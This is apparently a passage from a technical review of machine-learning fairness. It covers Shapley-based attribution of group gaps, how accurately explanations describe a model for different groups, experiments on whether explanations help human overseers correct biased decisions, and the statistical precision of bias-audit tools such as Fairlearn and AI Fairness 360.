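Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, apply Shapley values to the fairness gap instead of to individual predictions. For demographic parity, their formula amounts to a simple subtraction:

contribution of input i to the gap = average attribution of i in group A − average attribution of i in group B

A person's SHAP values add up to their output minus an average output that is the same for both groups, so the contributions of all the inputs add up to the gap in average output between the groups. In the postcode example, the average attribution for postcode, z, is 0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B, so its contribution is 0.50, which is the whole gap. For the later applicants, the averages are 0.10 and −0.10, and the contribution of 0.20 is again the whole gap.

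Begley and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that used US census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status contributed more than any other input to the model's accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women.

They then retrained the network to suppress the influence of sex. The output no longer depended on sex, and the attribution for sex fell to zero. But the gap in average predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and more than 98% of predictions on the test data stayed the same. The contributions of marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife) had increased. A company that tracked only the importance of sex would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem. The sum of the contributions reveals the error, because it cannot fall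 unless the gap does.

In a separate experiment, Begley and colleagues trained a correction that did reduce the gap. In the corrected model, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs. The model came closer to demographic parity partly by using sex, so checking the importance of sex would have been misleading here too.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a statistical test of whether an input contributes differently to the results of two groups. They also explain why it helps to look at each group separately. If a high income raises approval rates for both sexes but raises men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises the rate for men and lowers it for women, reducing its influence narrows the gap and also gets more women approved.

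Their own results show why it is risky to act on such a breakdown too quickly. They applied five related rules for dividing credit, including the Shapley value, to the same census data. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men. But Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was one of the main sources of the gap. One team fills in missing inputs from other people's records and the other drops them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

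Attributing the gap is a partial remedy, and it requires several things that ordinary attributions do not:

- The analyst must know the group of each person in the sample, even if the model does not use it. Many organisations do not collect this information.
- The sample must represent the people the model currently serves. A breakdown of last year's gap may not apply to this year's applicants.
- For equalized odds, the analyst also needs true outcomes, including those of refused applicants.
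- The analyst must choose the right output. If every member of group A has a predicted probability of 0.51 and every member of group B has 0.49, the gap in averages is 2 points. With a threshold of 0.5, the gap in approvals is 100 points. Attributing the yes-or-no decisions avoids this problem.

An analyst with all this information can calculate the gap without an explanation method. The attributions add a breakdown of the gap by input. This breakdown does not predict what will happen if the developers remove an input, as the experiment that removed sex showed. It also does not show whether an input's contribution is legitimate. Weekly hours, for example, may be a reasonable basis for predicting income even if they widen the gap between men and women.

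### What researchers have claimed for explanations

Deck and colleagues collected claims about explanations and fairness from articles published since 2016 and sorted them into seven types. They did not run experiments of their own. The table pairs each type of claim with one of the main caveats they discuss.

| Claim | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Explanations help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and a transparent model can be unfair |
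| They help people report on a model's fairness | The importance of a protected attribute does not determine any group fairness measure |
| They help people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about which group differences are acceptable |
| They help people reduce unfairness | Proxies remain, and removing group information can do harm |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | Selective or misleading explanations can distort that judgement |
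| They make people see a model as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair model |
| They help people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods provide few cues that are relevant to fairness |

The first four claims are about what explanations contain, and the postcode example refutes the simplest versions of them. The last three are about how people respond to explanations, so only experiments with users can settle them.

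A large attribution for a protected attribute may not indicate harm. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardized tests that predict success at college. Some applicants can afford to retake a test or pay for training and others cannot, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that ignores group membership will tend to apply the majority's pattern to everyone. A model that relies heavily on the protected attribute may be correcting for bias in the scores, and removing the attribute could make predictions worse for the disadvantaged group.

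They also object to defining a fair procedure as one that doesn't use protected attributes. Research on organisations lists other requirements, including consistency, accuracy and a way to correct wrong decisions. An attribution may help reveal an inconsistency, but a person who wants a decision corrected needs some way to appeal.

The review is more useful for learning the arguments than for judging how well explanations work, because it does not estimate how often they reveal real bias. Its main search dates from September 2022, so it does not cover most newer methods. Its central criticism, that authors rarely specify which kind of fairness an explanation should serve, still applies to any company that cites SHAP values as evidence of fairness.

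### Whether explanations can certify fair reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard argue for a more fundamental limit, which is that an explanation method cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair if it can only submit inputs to the model and observe the outputs. They count explanations as fair if people with the same task-relevant features get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. For any method restricted to inputs and outputs, they argue, there will always be a model that is fair in this sense and an unfair one for which the method produces identical explanations. They conclude that better algorithms will not remove this limit.

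The proof assumes that the auditor's test inputs differ from the inputs the model processes in use, and that the two models behave alike on the test inputs but differently in use. An auditor who explains a genuine random sample of real decisions is therefore better protected than the proof assumes, but only while the sample is up to date. An auditor who looked only at decisions about the applicants in the German dataset could not distinguish the two rules for car loans, even though nobody had deceived them.

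Popoola and Sheppard also make the causal argument that detecting unfair reasoning would require knowing how the model would have explained its decision about the same person in another group, which nobody can observe. But their definition compares different people who share the relevant features, and an auditor can make that comparison from records if both groups include such people. Deciding which features are relevant is harder, because an auditor can't determine this from the data or the model. If postcode is relevant, the postcode model passes, because everyone with z = 1 gets the same explanation. If postcode is a proxy, the definition excludes it from the relevant features, and the model fails because members of group A get the favourable explanation more often.

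The argument is about the fairness of explanations and does not imply that unfair outcomes are undetectable, since the lender could find the 50-point gap by counting approvals. Still, the conclusion is a sound warning to auditors who rely on explanations alone, especially since a developer can deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

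Even an explanation that is not designed to mislead may describe a model more accurately for one group than for another. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* using fidelity, the degree to which a simple explanation model reproduces the original model's outputs. They explained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, which covered income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending.

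Average fidelity was above 85%, but it varied widely between groups on two of the four datasets. On the law school data, which covers five racial groups, LIME's agreement with the neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served group than on average. On the income data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The differences were below 3 points on the other two datasets. They were generally smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear explanations can approximate a linear model more easily.

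SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every input, because its attributions add up exactly to the model's output. This result partly reflects a limitation of the measure, since an explanation can reproduce the output and still attribute it to the wrong inputs. When the researchers restricted explanations to fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep them readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

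Fidelity matters for bias detection because people sometimes judge a model's fairness from its simpler imitation. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in the imitation − gap in the original = average error in one group − average error in the other

where the gap is in selection rates and the error is the imitation's output minus the original's. Suppose a model approves half of each group. Its imitation wrongly approves an extra 10% of group A and wrongly refuses 10% of group B. Fidelity is 90% in both groups, but the imitation approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. An auditor would find a 20-point gap that does not exist in the real model. With the errors reversed, the imitation could hide a real one. Equal fidelity is therefore not enough, because the direction of the errors matters too.

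Attempts to reduce the gaps in explanation quality between groups have only partly worked. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's explanations with extra weight on the cases that a first attempt got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Balancing the groups in the training data for a decision-tree explanation usually made little difference. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so a developer cannot guess in advance which group to check.

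In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people and varied one feature of the data at a time to find what causes gaps in explanation fidelity between groups. Having few members of a group in the training data had little effect, with a largest gap of 1.6 points. Covariate shift had a larger effect. When the training data covered only 20% of the range of one input for the disadvantaged group, the gap for a neural network that used group membership was 4.5 points, compared with 0.2 points when the data covered the full range. A lender faces a similar situation when new applicants from one group are unlike any it has seen before. The result suggests that explanations can become less reliable for that group just when the model's results for it most need checking.

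By far the largest gap, 27.6 points, arose when the relation between an input and the outcome differed strongly between the groups. Mhasawade and colleagues call this concept shift, but they measured a difference between groups at one time, not the effect of a relation changing after deployment. The gaps were also larger when developers left out a protected attribute that affected the relation, so removing the attribute to make a model look neutral can make its explanations worse. These results come from simulations that used only LIME, and the exact sizes would differ elsewhere. On the real income data, with equal numbers of men and women in training, the gaps were between 4.6 and 7.8 points.

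### Models that are interpretable by design

A model that people can read directly has no separate explanation that could misrepresent it more for one group than another. This strengthens Rudin's case for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Popoola and Sheppard reach a similar view by comparing designs against five requirements for fair explanations. They judge that designs such as scorecards can meet four and partly meet the other, which is that people in every group should be able to understand an explanation and act on it. SHAP and LIME fail two and only partly meet the other three. These ratings come from argument, not experiments, but readable models do have an advantage, because an auditor with the actual rules can look for suspicious inputs directly instead of inferring them from test queries.

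The postcode model is as interpretable as a model can be, since its only rule is to approve applicants with z = 1. Anyone who reads the rule can ask why a postcode should decide who gets a loan, which is a good reason to prefer it to a black box. But the rule is the same whether the gap between the groups is 50 points, 20 points or zero. The gap depends on what share of each group lives in the favoured districts, which the lender can only learn by collecting data on both groups and updating it as people move.

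## Whether explanations help people notice and correct unfair decisions

Organisations that leave the final decision to a person often expect explanations to make the outcome fairer. They assume that the person will read the explanation, recognise that the model treats a group unfairly, and override the recommendations that are wrong, and that these overrides will shrink the gap between the groups. For example, a loan officer who sees that a postcode counted heavily against an applicant has to realise that postcode is a proxy for group membership, and then approve the applicants the model would refuse who would repay, without approving those who would default.

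The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's explicit mention of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is right.

Experiments have generally failed to confirm that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model, according to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that many studies found explanations made people worse at this. Even where explanations improved accuracy, they may only have persuaded people to follow a model that was usually right.

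### Recognising unfairness

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people notice unfair decisions, but not whether they correct them. In the study, 160 US crowd workers each saw six predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each one. A logistic regression made the predictions from the COMPAS data, either in their original form or after processing that removed most of the effect of race. With the original data, changing a defendant's race changed the prediction in 23 of about 1,000 test cases. Each participant saw two of these cases and four others.

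The explanations came in four styles. Two described the model or its data in general, one by giving the weight of each input and the other by giving the outcomes of people in each category. The other two explained the individual case, one by listing changes that would have altered the prediction and the other by describing the outcomes of similar defendants.

Participants rated the model trained on the original data as less fair, and they rated race-dependent cases lower than other cases. Case-level explanations tended to widen that gap between cases. The clearest result was that listing the changes that would alter a prediction exposed race-dependent cases better than giving the weights (p = 0.02). This is unsurprising, since such a list can show directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

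The effect also depended on people's prior beliefs. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral input, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. People who learn from an explanation that a model uses race may therefore not object. The experiment also made unfairness easier to recognize than it would be in practice, because a third of the cases shown were race-dependent, compared with about 2% of the test data. Participants could not override predictions, so the study provides no evidence on whether explanations help people correct unfair decisions.

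### Direct bias and proxies

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether people noticed unfairness and what they decided. Its 350 participants predicted whether applicants on a lending website would repay on time. The study used real loan records but assigned each applicant a gender so that repayment was more common among men. The model recommended 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.67.

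The model used gender directly for some participants and the applicant's university for others, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender. Some participants saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. After judging ten applicants, all participants learned that the model had favoured men, and some of those in the university condition also learned which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

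The table shows the main effects. Parity is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, so a positive change is an improvement.

| Change in what participants saw | Fairness rating of the model (1 to 5) | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, model uses gender | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| Explanations added, model uses university | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations, university | −0.43 | +0.10 |
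| Bias and proxy disclosed to people with explanations, university | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Bias and proxy disclosed to people without explanations, university | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none of them, university | −0.46 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Explanations helped people recognise the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. Yet the approval rate for women fell in both cases, by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and 7 points when it used university. The charts seem to have given participants reasons to agree with the model. Some justified refusing applicants from women's colleges by writing that the applicant had not gone to a good college. One participant wrote after the disclosure that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

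Disclosing the proxy helped people who had explanations, mostly by undoing the harm the explanations had caused. Their final decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who received neither explanations nor disclosures. Everyone judged the second set of applicants after a disclosure, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

The combined decisions of people and model were fairer than the model's own in every condition. Explanations raised estimated accuracy by 2 to 4 points, probably because women repaid less often in the constructed data, so approving fewer women matched the data better. An organisation that measured only accuracy would have considered the explanations a success.

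### Overriding the right cases

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice and correct unfair decisions. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid a bonus for correct answers. One group saw LIME highlight words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", another saw it highlight words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife", and a third saw no highlights. The two sets of highlights came from different models, but the models' recommendations were identical.

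Eight of the 14 recommendations were right. The other six all matched gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

People who saw gendered words gave the model an average fairness rating of 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words. Participants with the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those with the highest overrode 31%. On average, seeing gendered words instead of job-related ones raised the override rate by 4.5 percentage points, as Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*

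The extra overrides did not improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. These differences were not significant. Following every recommendation would have given 57% accuracy. Neither kind of highlight helped people distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones.

Without highlights, participants mislabelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, while job-related highlights widened it.

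The gap shrank because people who saw gendered words more often rejected the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not it was correct. The set of biographies included four women professors, and the model labelled three of them as teachers, an error rate of 75%. If a participant overrides one of these wrong labels and also overrides the correct label of one woman teacher, the error rate for women professors drops to 50%. The model labelled all the men professors correctly, so the gap between women and men professors shrinks by 25 points, while the total number of correct answers stays at eight.

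Schoeffer and colleagues see some value in such a shift in errors, since it can distribute mistakes more evenly. However, this works only if the model's errors follow the stereotype that people are trying to counter, and it also depends on which words the explanation highlights. A model that relies on plausible, job-related proxies would look fair, so people would be less likely to correct it.

### Professionals who received a warning

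Crowd workers may be less careful than people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

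Some participants received no AI advice. Others received advice from either a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality as inputs, or a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The advice included a LIME-based grade for each characteristic. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, but neither closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following all the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion instead of automation bias.

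Even so, the advice affected who was chosen. Professionals without AI advice favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led participants to favour men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. An overseer who often ignores a discriminatory model can still pass on some of its bias.

Everyone who received AI advice also received explanations, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from that of the advice. Displaying the grade for gender and warning participants about discrimination did not make them rely less on the generic model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. They also put their company's interests ahead of their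 own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

### Displays of a model's group error rates

A display of group error rates or selection rates shows a fairness gap directly, unlike an explanation of a single prediction. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, parity improved significantly only after participants learned the model's approval rates for men and women. This suggests that some benefits credited to explanations may come from group statistics.

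Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart showing a model's bias. They asked 48 people without professional experience to grant or deny parole to candidates, using profiles from modified COMPAS data. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and the chart. The chart showed how far the model's precision differed between ethnic groups and how much each input contributed to the difference. The researchers generated the chart's figures at random and made half of the recommendations wrong, so neither the chart nor the recommendations could help people identify the right cases.

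For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference between the rates at which the participant denied parole to two groups. The table gives the averages in percentage points, along with the gap that deciding by coin flip would produce.

| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
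| Gap expected from coin flips | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. They report in the abstract that the improvement was significant compared with unaided decisions but only marginal compared with AI advice without the chart, although they call both improvements significant in the paper's conclusion.

The different numbers of decisions make even the first comparison doubtful. Someone who decides by coin flip will rarely deny parole at exactly the same rate in both groups, and the difference tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. With m candidates from each group, the expected gap is

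expected gap = C(2m, m) / 4ᵐ

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from 2m. For eight decisions, m is 4 and the gap is 70/256, or 27.3 points. The reported gaps fall almost exactly as chance predicts. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but their results are hard to distinguish from those of unbiased coins. They are therefore weak evidence that the chart reduced bias.

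The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. This improvement is doubtful too, because half of the candidates reoffended, and 60% accuracy therefore implies that at least 56% of all denials were correct. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging over people who each denied parole only a few times.

The chart did not significantly reduce automation bias, measured as how often people agreed with the AI (58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it, p = 0.31). It also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. When asked about the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. A better test would give every condition the same number of decisions and show the error rates of a real model.

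### Explanations when the data change

None of the five experiments included a change in the population or the model's errors between the explanation and a later decision. The closest evidence concerns accuracy and reliance, not fairness gaps. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that people's performance with AI help differed clearly between cases that resembled the training data and cases that did not. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful, but they improved performance little and may have reinforced people's biases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on a model when the data differed from its training data, even though the model performed worse on those data.

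A change in the data could also make a useful disclosure misleading. If a women's college started admitting men, for example, the list of universities associated with women would be out of date, and a loan officer who had learned to override refusals of the college's graduates would increasingly be helping men.

Habits of overriding could cause similar problems. If developers retrained the occupation model so that it labelled every woman correctly, a person who kept overriding a third of the "teacher" labels given to women would mislabel a third of women teachers. Such habits may last. In an experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), cited by Goyal and colleagues, explanations of a model led people to make less fair decisions even after they could no longer see its predictions.

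Researchers could test whether people notice when what they learned from a model's explanations no longer applies. Participants would first learn from explanations of one model, and then researchers would change the applicants or the model's errors. Some participants would receive updated explanations, others updated group error rates, and others nothing new. Researchers would then compare participants' overrides and the resulting fairness gaps across these three conditions.

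## What bias-detection tools measure, and how precisely

Free toolkits make it easy to calculate a model's error rates by group. The best known include AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Their arithmetic is simple and seldom wrong. Mistakes are more likely to come from the data and definitions that users supply, or from treating an estimate as an exact figure.

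### Inputs, choices and results

Fairlearn needs each person's recorded outcome, the model's prediction and the person's group. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairlearn* that the tool's main component splits the records by group, calculates the chosen measures for each group, and compares the groups by difference or ratio. For the 2,000 loan applicants in the first section, it would return selection rates of 65% and 50%, a gap of 15 percentage points, and true positive rates of 80% for both groups, a gap of zero.

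AI Fairness 360 also requires the user to specify which group is privileged and which outcome is favourable. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, count more than 71 measures in the toolkit, many of which come from the confusion matrix, and say that no single measure is best in every context. Some are easy to misread, such as the "average odds difference", which averages the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. If a model has a true positive rate 10 points lower and a false positive rate 10 points higher in one group, the gaps cancel out and the average is zero, even though the model is less accurate for that group.

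The user has to make four decisions before running the software.

Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, demonstrate Aequitas, a web tool that passes or fails a model on each fairness measure the user selects. On the Adult census data, a model failed on "equal parity" because it predicted a high income for 4% as many Asian and Pacific Islander people as white people. But equal parity requires equal numbers of these predictions for every group, so a model will usually fail on a small group however well it treats that group's members.

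Bias-detection tools need separate categories, but some characteristics are continuous. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* gives the example of the melanin content of skin, which users have to divide into bands. The choice of bands can change the measured gap between groups.

One common tolerance accepts a difference in selection rates of up to 10 percentage points, while another accepts a ratio of at least 80%. Selection rates of 11% and 2% pass the first test but fall far short of the second, with a ratio of about 18%.

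The records used in an audit must represent the people the model will serve. In the earlier advertising campaign example, the false positive rate in group b rose from 27% to 48% because the applicants changed. An audit of 10,000 past defaulters would have put the rate at 27%, plus or minus 1 point. That interval covers only sampling error, so it would not have reflected the 21-point rise. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* warns that unrepresentative data are likely to be a bigger problem in practice than the other limitations of its intervals.

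### Sampling error

Suppose an auditor observes true positive rates TPRₐ and TPR_b, based on nₐ and n_b positive cases. The 95% interval for the gap is approximately

(TPRₐ − TPR_b) ± 1.96 × √( TPRₐ(1 − TPRₐ)/nₐ + TPR_b(1 − TPR_b)/n_b )

Only people with a positive outcome count towards n. The lender's gap of zero compares 750 repayers in group a with 500 in group b. If the 2,000 applicants are a sample, the interval around that gap is therefore ±4.5 points.

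The smaller group largely determines the width. If both rates are near 0.8, with 2,000 positive cases in one group and 50 in the other, the square root is

√(0.16/2,000 + 0.16/50) = 0.057

and the interval is ±11 points. Doubling the larger group to 4,000 cases makes almost no difference. To narrow the interval to ±5 points, the auditor needs about 280 positive cases in the smaller group. If one in ten of its members has the outcome, that means records on about 2,800 people. With groups of equal size, each would need about 490 positive cases. Small numbers also explain the imprecise estimates for women in the study of US veterans.

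With an interval of ±11 points, an auditor will miss a true gap of 11 points about half the time, because the estimate will fall short of statistical significance. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057, or 16 points.

Dividing the data makes this worse. The table assumes that the 2,000 and 50 cases cover one year and are spread evenly across the quarters, and that all rates stay near 0.8.

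| Comparison | Positive cases in each group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full year | 2,000 and 50 | ±11 points |
| Full year, half of the smaller group (such as its women) | 2,000 and 25 | ±16 points |
| One quarter | 500 and 12.5 | ±22 points |
| One quarter, half of the smaller group | 500 and 6.25 | ±32 points |
| Change in the gap between two quarters | 500 and 12.5 in each quarter | ±32 points |

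The last row matters most for fairness drift. If a gap grew by 20 points from one quarter to the next, this auditor probably could not distinguish the change from chance.

The formula is only a rough guide when there are so few cases. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses it only if each group has at least 30 people with each prediction. Otherwise, the paper uses a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible and updates this with the data. The method then draws many pairs of rates from the result and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps between the two rates. For 2,000 and 50 cases, the formula and the Bayesian method give intervals of nearly the same width.

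Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group in which a test can find evidence of bias. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, to show a significant gap in selection rates. Even with equal treatment, the chance of 35 refusals in a row is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. That chance is higher in a smaller group, so a test at the usual significance level can't detect discrimination there even if the model refuses every member.

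Many audits ignore sampling error and compare the observed gap with a fixed tolerance. When Ferrara and colleagues randomly divided the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times, the gap for one small group exceeded a 10-point tolerance in about half of the divisions. They propose calling a gap a violation if it is statistically significant. That solves the problem of unstable verdicts, but in a large enough dataset even a trivial gap is significant. We would keep a tolerance and compare the gap's whole confidence interval with it. A gap of 3 points, plus or minus 1, is within a 10-point tolerance, but a gap of 3 points, plus or minus 11, could exceed it.

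### Intersecting groups

A model can treat women and black people acceptably on average but treat black women badly. Checking for this requires measuring many small groups separately. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes-or-no attributes, a three-way gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. If an auditor had records on 100,000 people, the average group would contain about 39 people, and only about four of them would be positive cases at a base rate of 10%.

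Very small groups can dominate the results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used Fairlearn to examine a model's predictions for 1,235 defendants in the COMPAS data. The equalized-odds gap across racial groups was 100 points, the largest possible. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and without those two groups the gap was 29.6 points. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* strongly recommends displaying the number of people beside every measure, which would make such mistakes easy to spot.

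Dropping small groups makes the figures more stable, but unfair treatment of their members then goes unchecked. Another approach multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. A 70-point gap in accuracy counts as only 0.7 points for a group that makes up 1% of the data. If the auditor collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20%, the same gap counts as 14 points, so organisations get better results by collecting less.

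Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of performance in every group and deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 70%. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below that level. An observed accuracy of 60% in a group of 50 people would pass, because the upper limit of a one-sided interval is 71%. A "pessimist" accepts the model only if the data show that every group is above the minimum. The model would fail this test with an observed accuracy of 80% in a group of 25, because the lower limit is 67%. Statistics can't determine which rule is right, but the pessimist's rule gives organisations a reason to collect more data on small groups.

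### Many groups and many measures

An audit of ten groups on three measures involves 30 tests. If the model is fair on all of them and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

This assumes the tests are independent. Fairness measures calculated for the same people overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but still far above 5%. Repeating the audit over time adds more tests.

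The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, this widens the interval for 2,000 and 50 cases from ±11 to ±18 points. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 5% × rank/m, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms.

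Software that searches for the worst-treated groups performs many comparisons automatically. Lenders and Calders illustrate DiscriLens, a visual tool of this kind, with a group of 11 highly educated people in the Adult data who worked more than 65 hours a week. The model predicted a high income for four of the six men and none of the five women. If four favourable predictions were assigned at random among these 11 people, all four would go to men 4.5% of the time. A search through hundreds of groups would therefore find many such patterns by chance.

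Reporting only the largest gap between groups causes a related problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of group differences, including this gap, are too large on average because noise raises some groups' results and lowers others'. If a model is 80% accurate for everyone and an auditor divides 5,000 people into equal groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed accuracy is about 5.5 points with 10 groups and about 28 points with 100. If the 10 groups are age bands and the 100 are languages, someone comparing the gaps might conclude that the model discriminates more by language than by age, when the difference comes only from the number of groups.

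A confidence interval for a bias measure can be inaccurate. Fairlearn has offered intervals since version 0.10.0, but users have to switch them on. It calculates them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original records, with replacement, and recalculating the measure each time. This resampling adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues tested bootstrapping on the variance in performance across 100 groups. In simulations where every group had the same true performance, so the true variance was zero, the ordinary 95% interval never contained zero. After they subtracted both rounds of noise, the interval contained zero more than 99% of the time. On the Adult data, differences in true positive rates by race and by age were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

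Fairlearn's interval for the largest gap probably has the same defect. That gap cannot be negative, so the lower end of its interval will almost never reach zero. Choosing pairs of groups in advance and calculating the signed difference for each pair is safer.

An organisation can calculate dozens of measures and publish only the few that look good. Ferrara and colleagues therefore urge auditors to report every measure they tested. Choosing the main measure before seeing the results would also help.

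### Clean results from audits that were too small

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested its audit method on simulated data with a known 15-point gap for one group. The method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and collecting more data, combining groups, or adopting safeguards that do not depend on statistical significance.

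Default settings can matter as much as sample size. *FairTree* (2026) compared several methods for finding groups with unusually high error, using samples of 100 to 1,000 people. At its default threshold, one existing tool, SliceLine, detected nothing in any of the 24 conditions, though 20 of them contained a real difference.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit for medical risk models and released the code and data needed to reproduce it. They simulated 16 prediction tasks with 12,000 patients each and compared groups on 15 characteristics. The table shows the average equalized-odds gap for some of these characteristics. It also shows the smallest gap the audit should detect 80% of the time, given the number of positive cases in the smallest group.

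| Characteristic | Average gap | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Education | 42 points | 40 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Transportation | 12 points | 18 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The audit never found a significant gap by age, but it could not reliably have detected one of 11 points. If a report stated only "no significant difference", readers could not tell whether there was no gap or the audit had failed to detect one. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the number of positive cases and the smallest detectable gap beside each result. The smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide, since the gap by transportation was significant in every task despite being smaller. One reason may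 be that the smallest group determines the detectable gap, while the largest gap can be between bigger groups.

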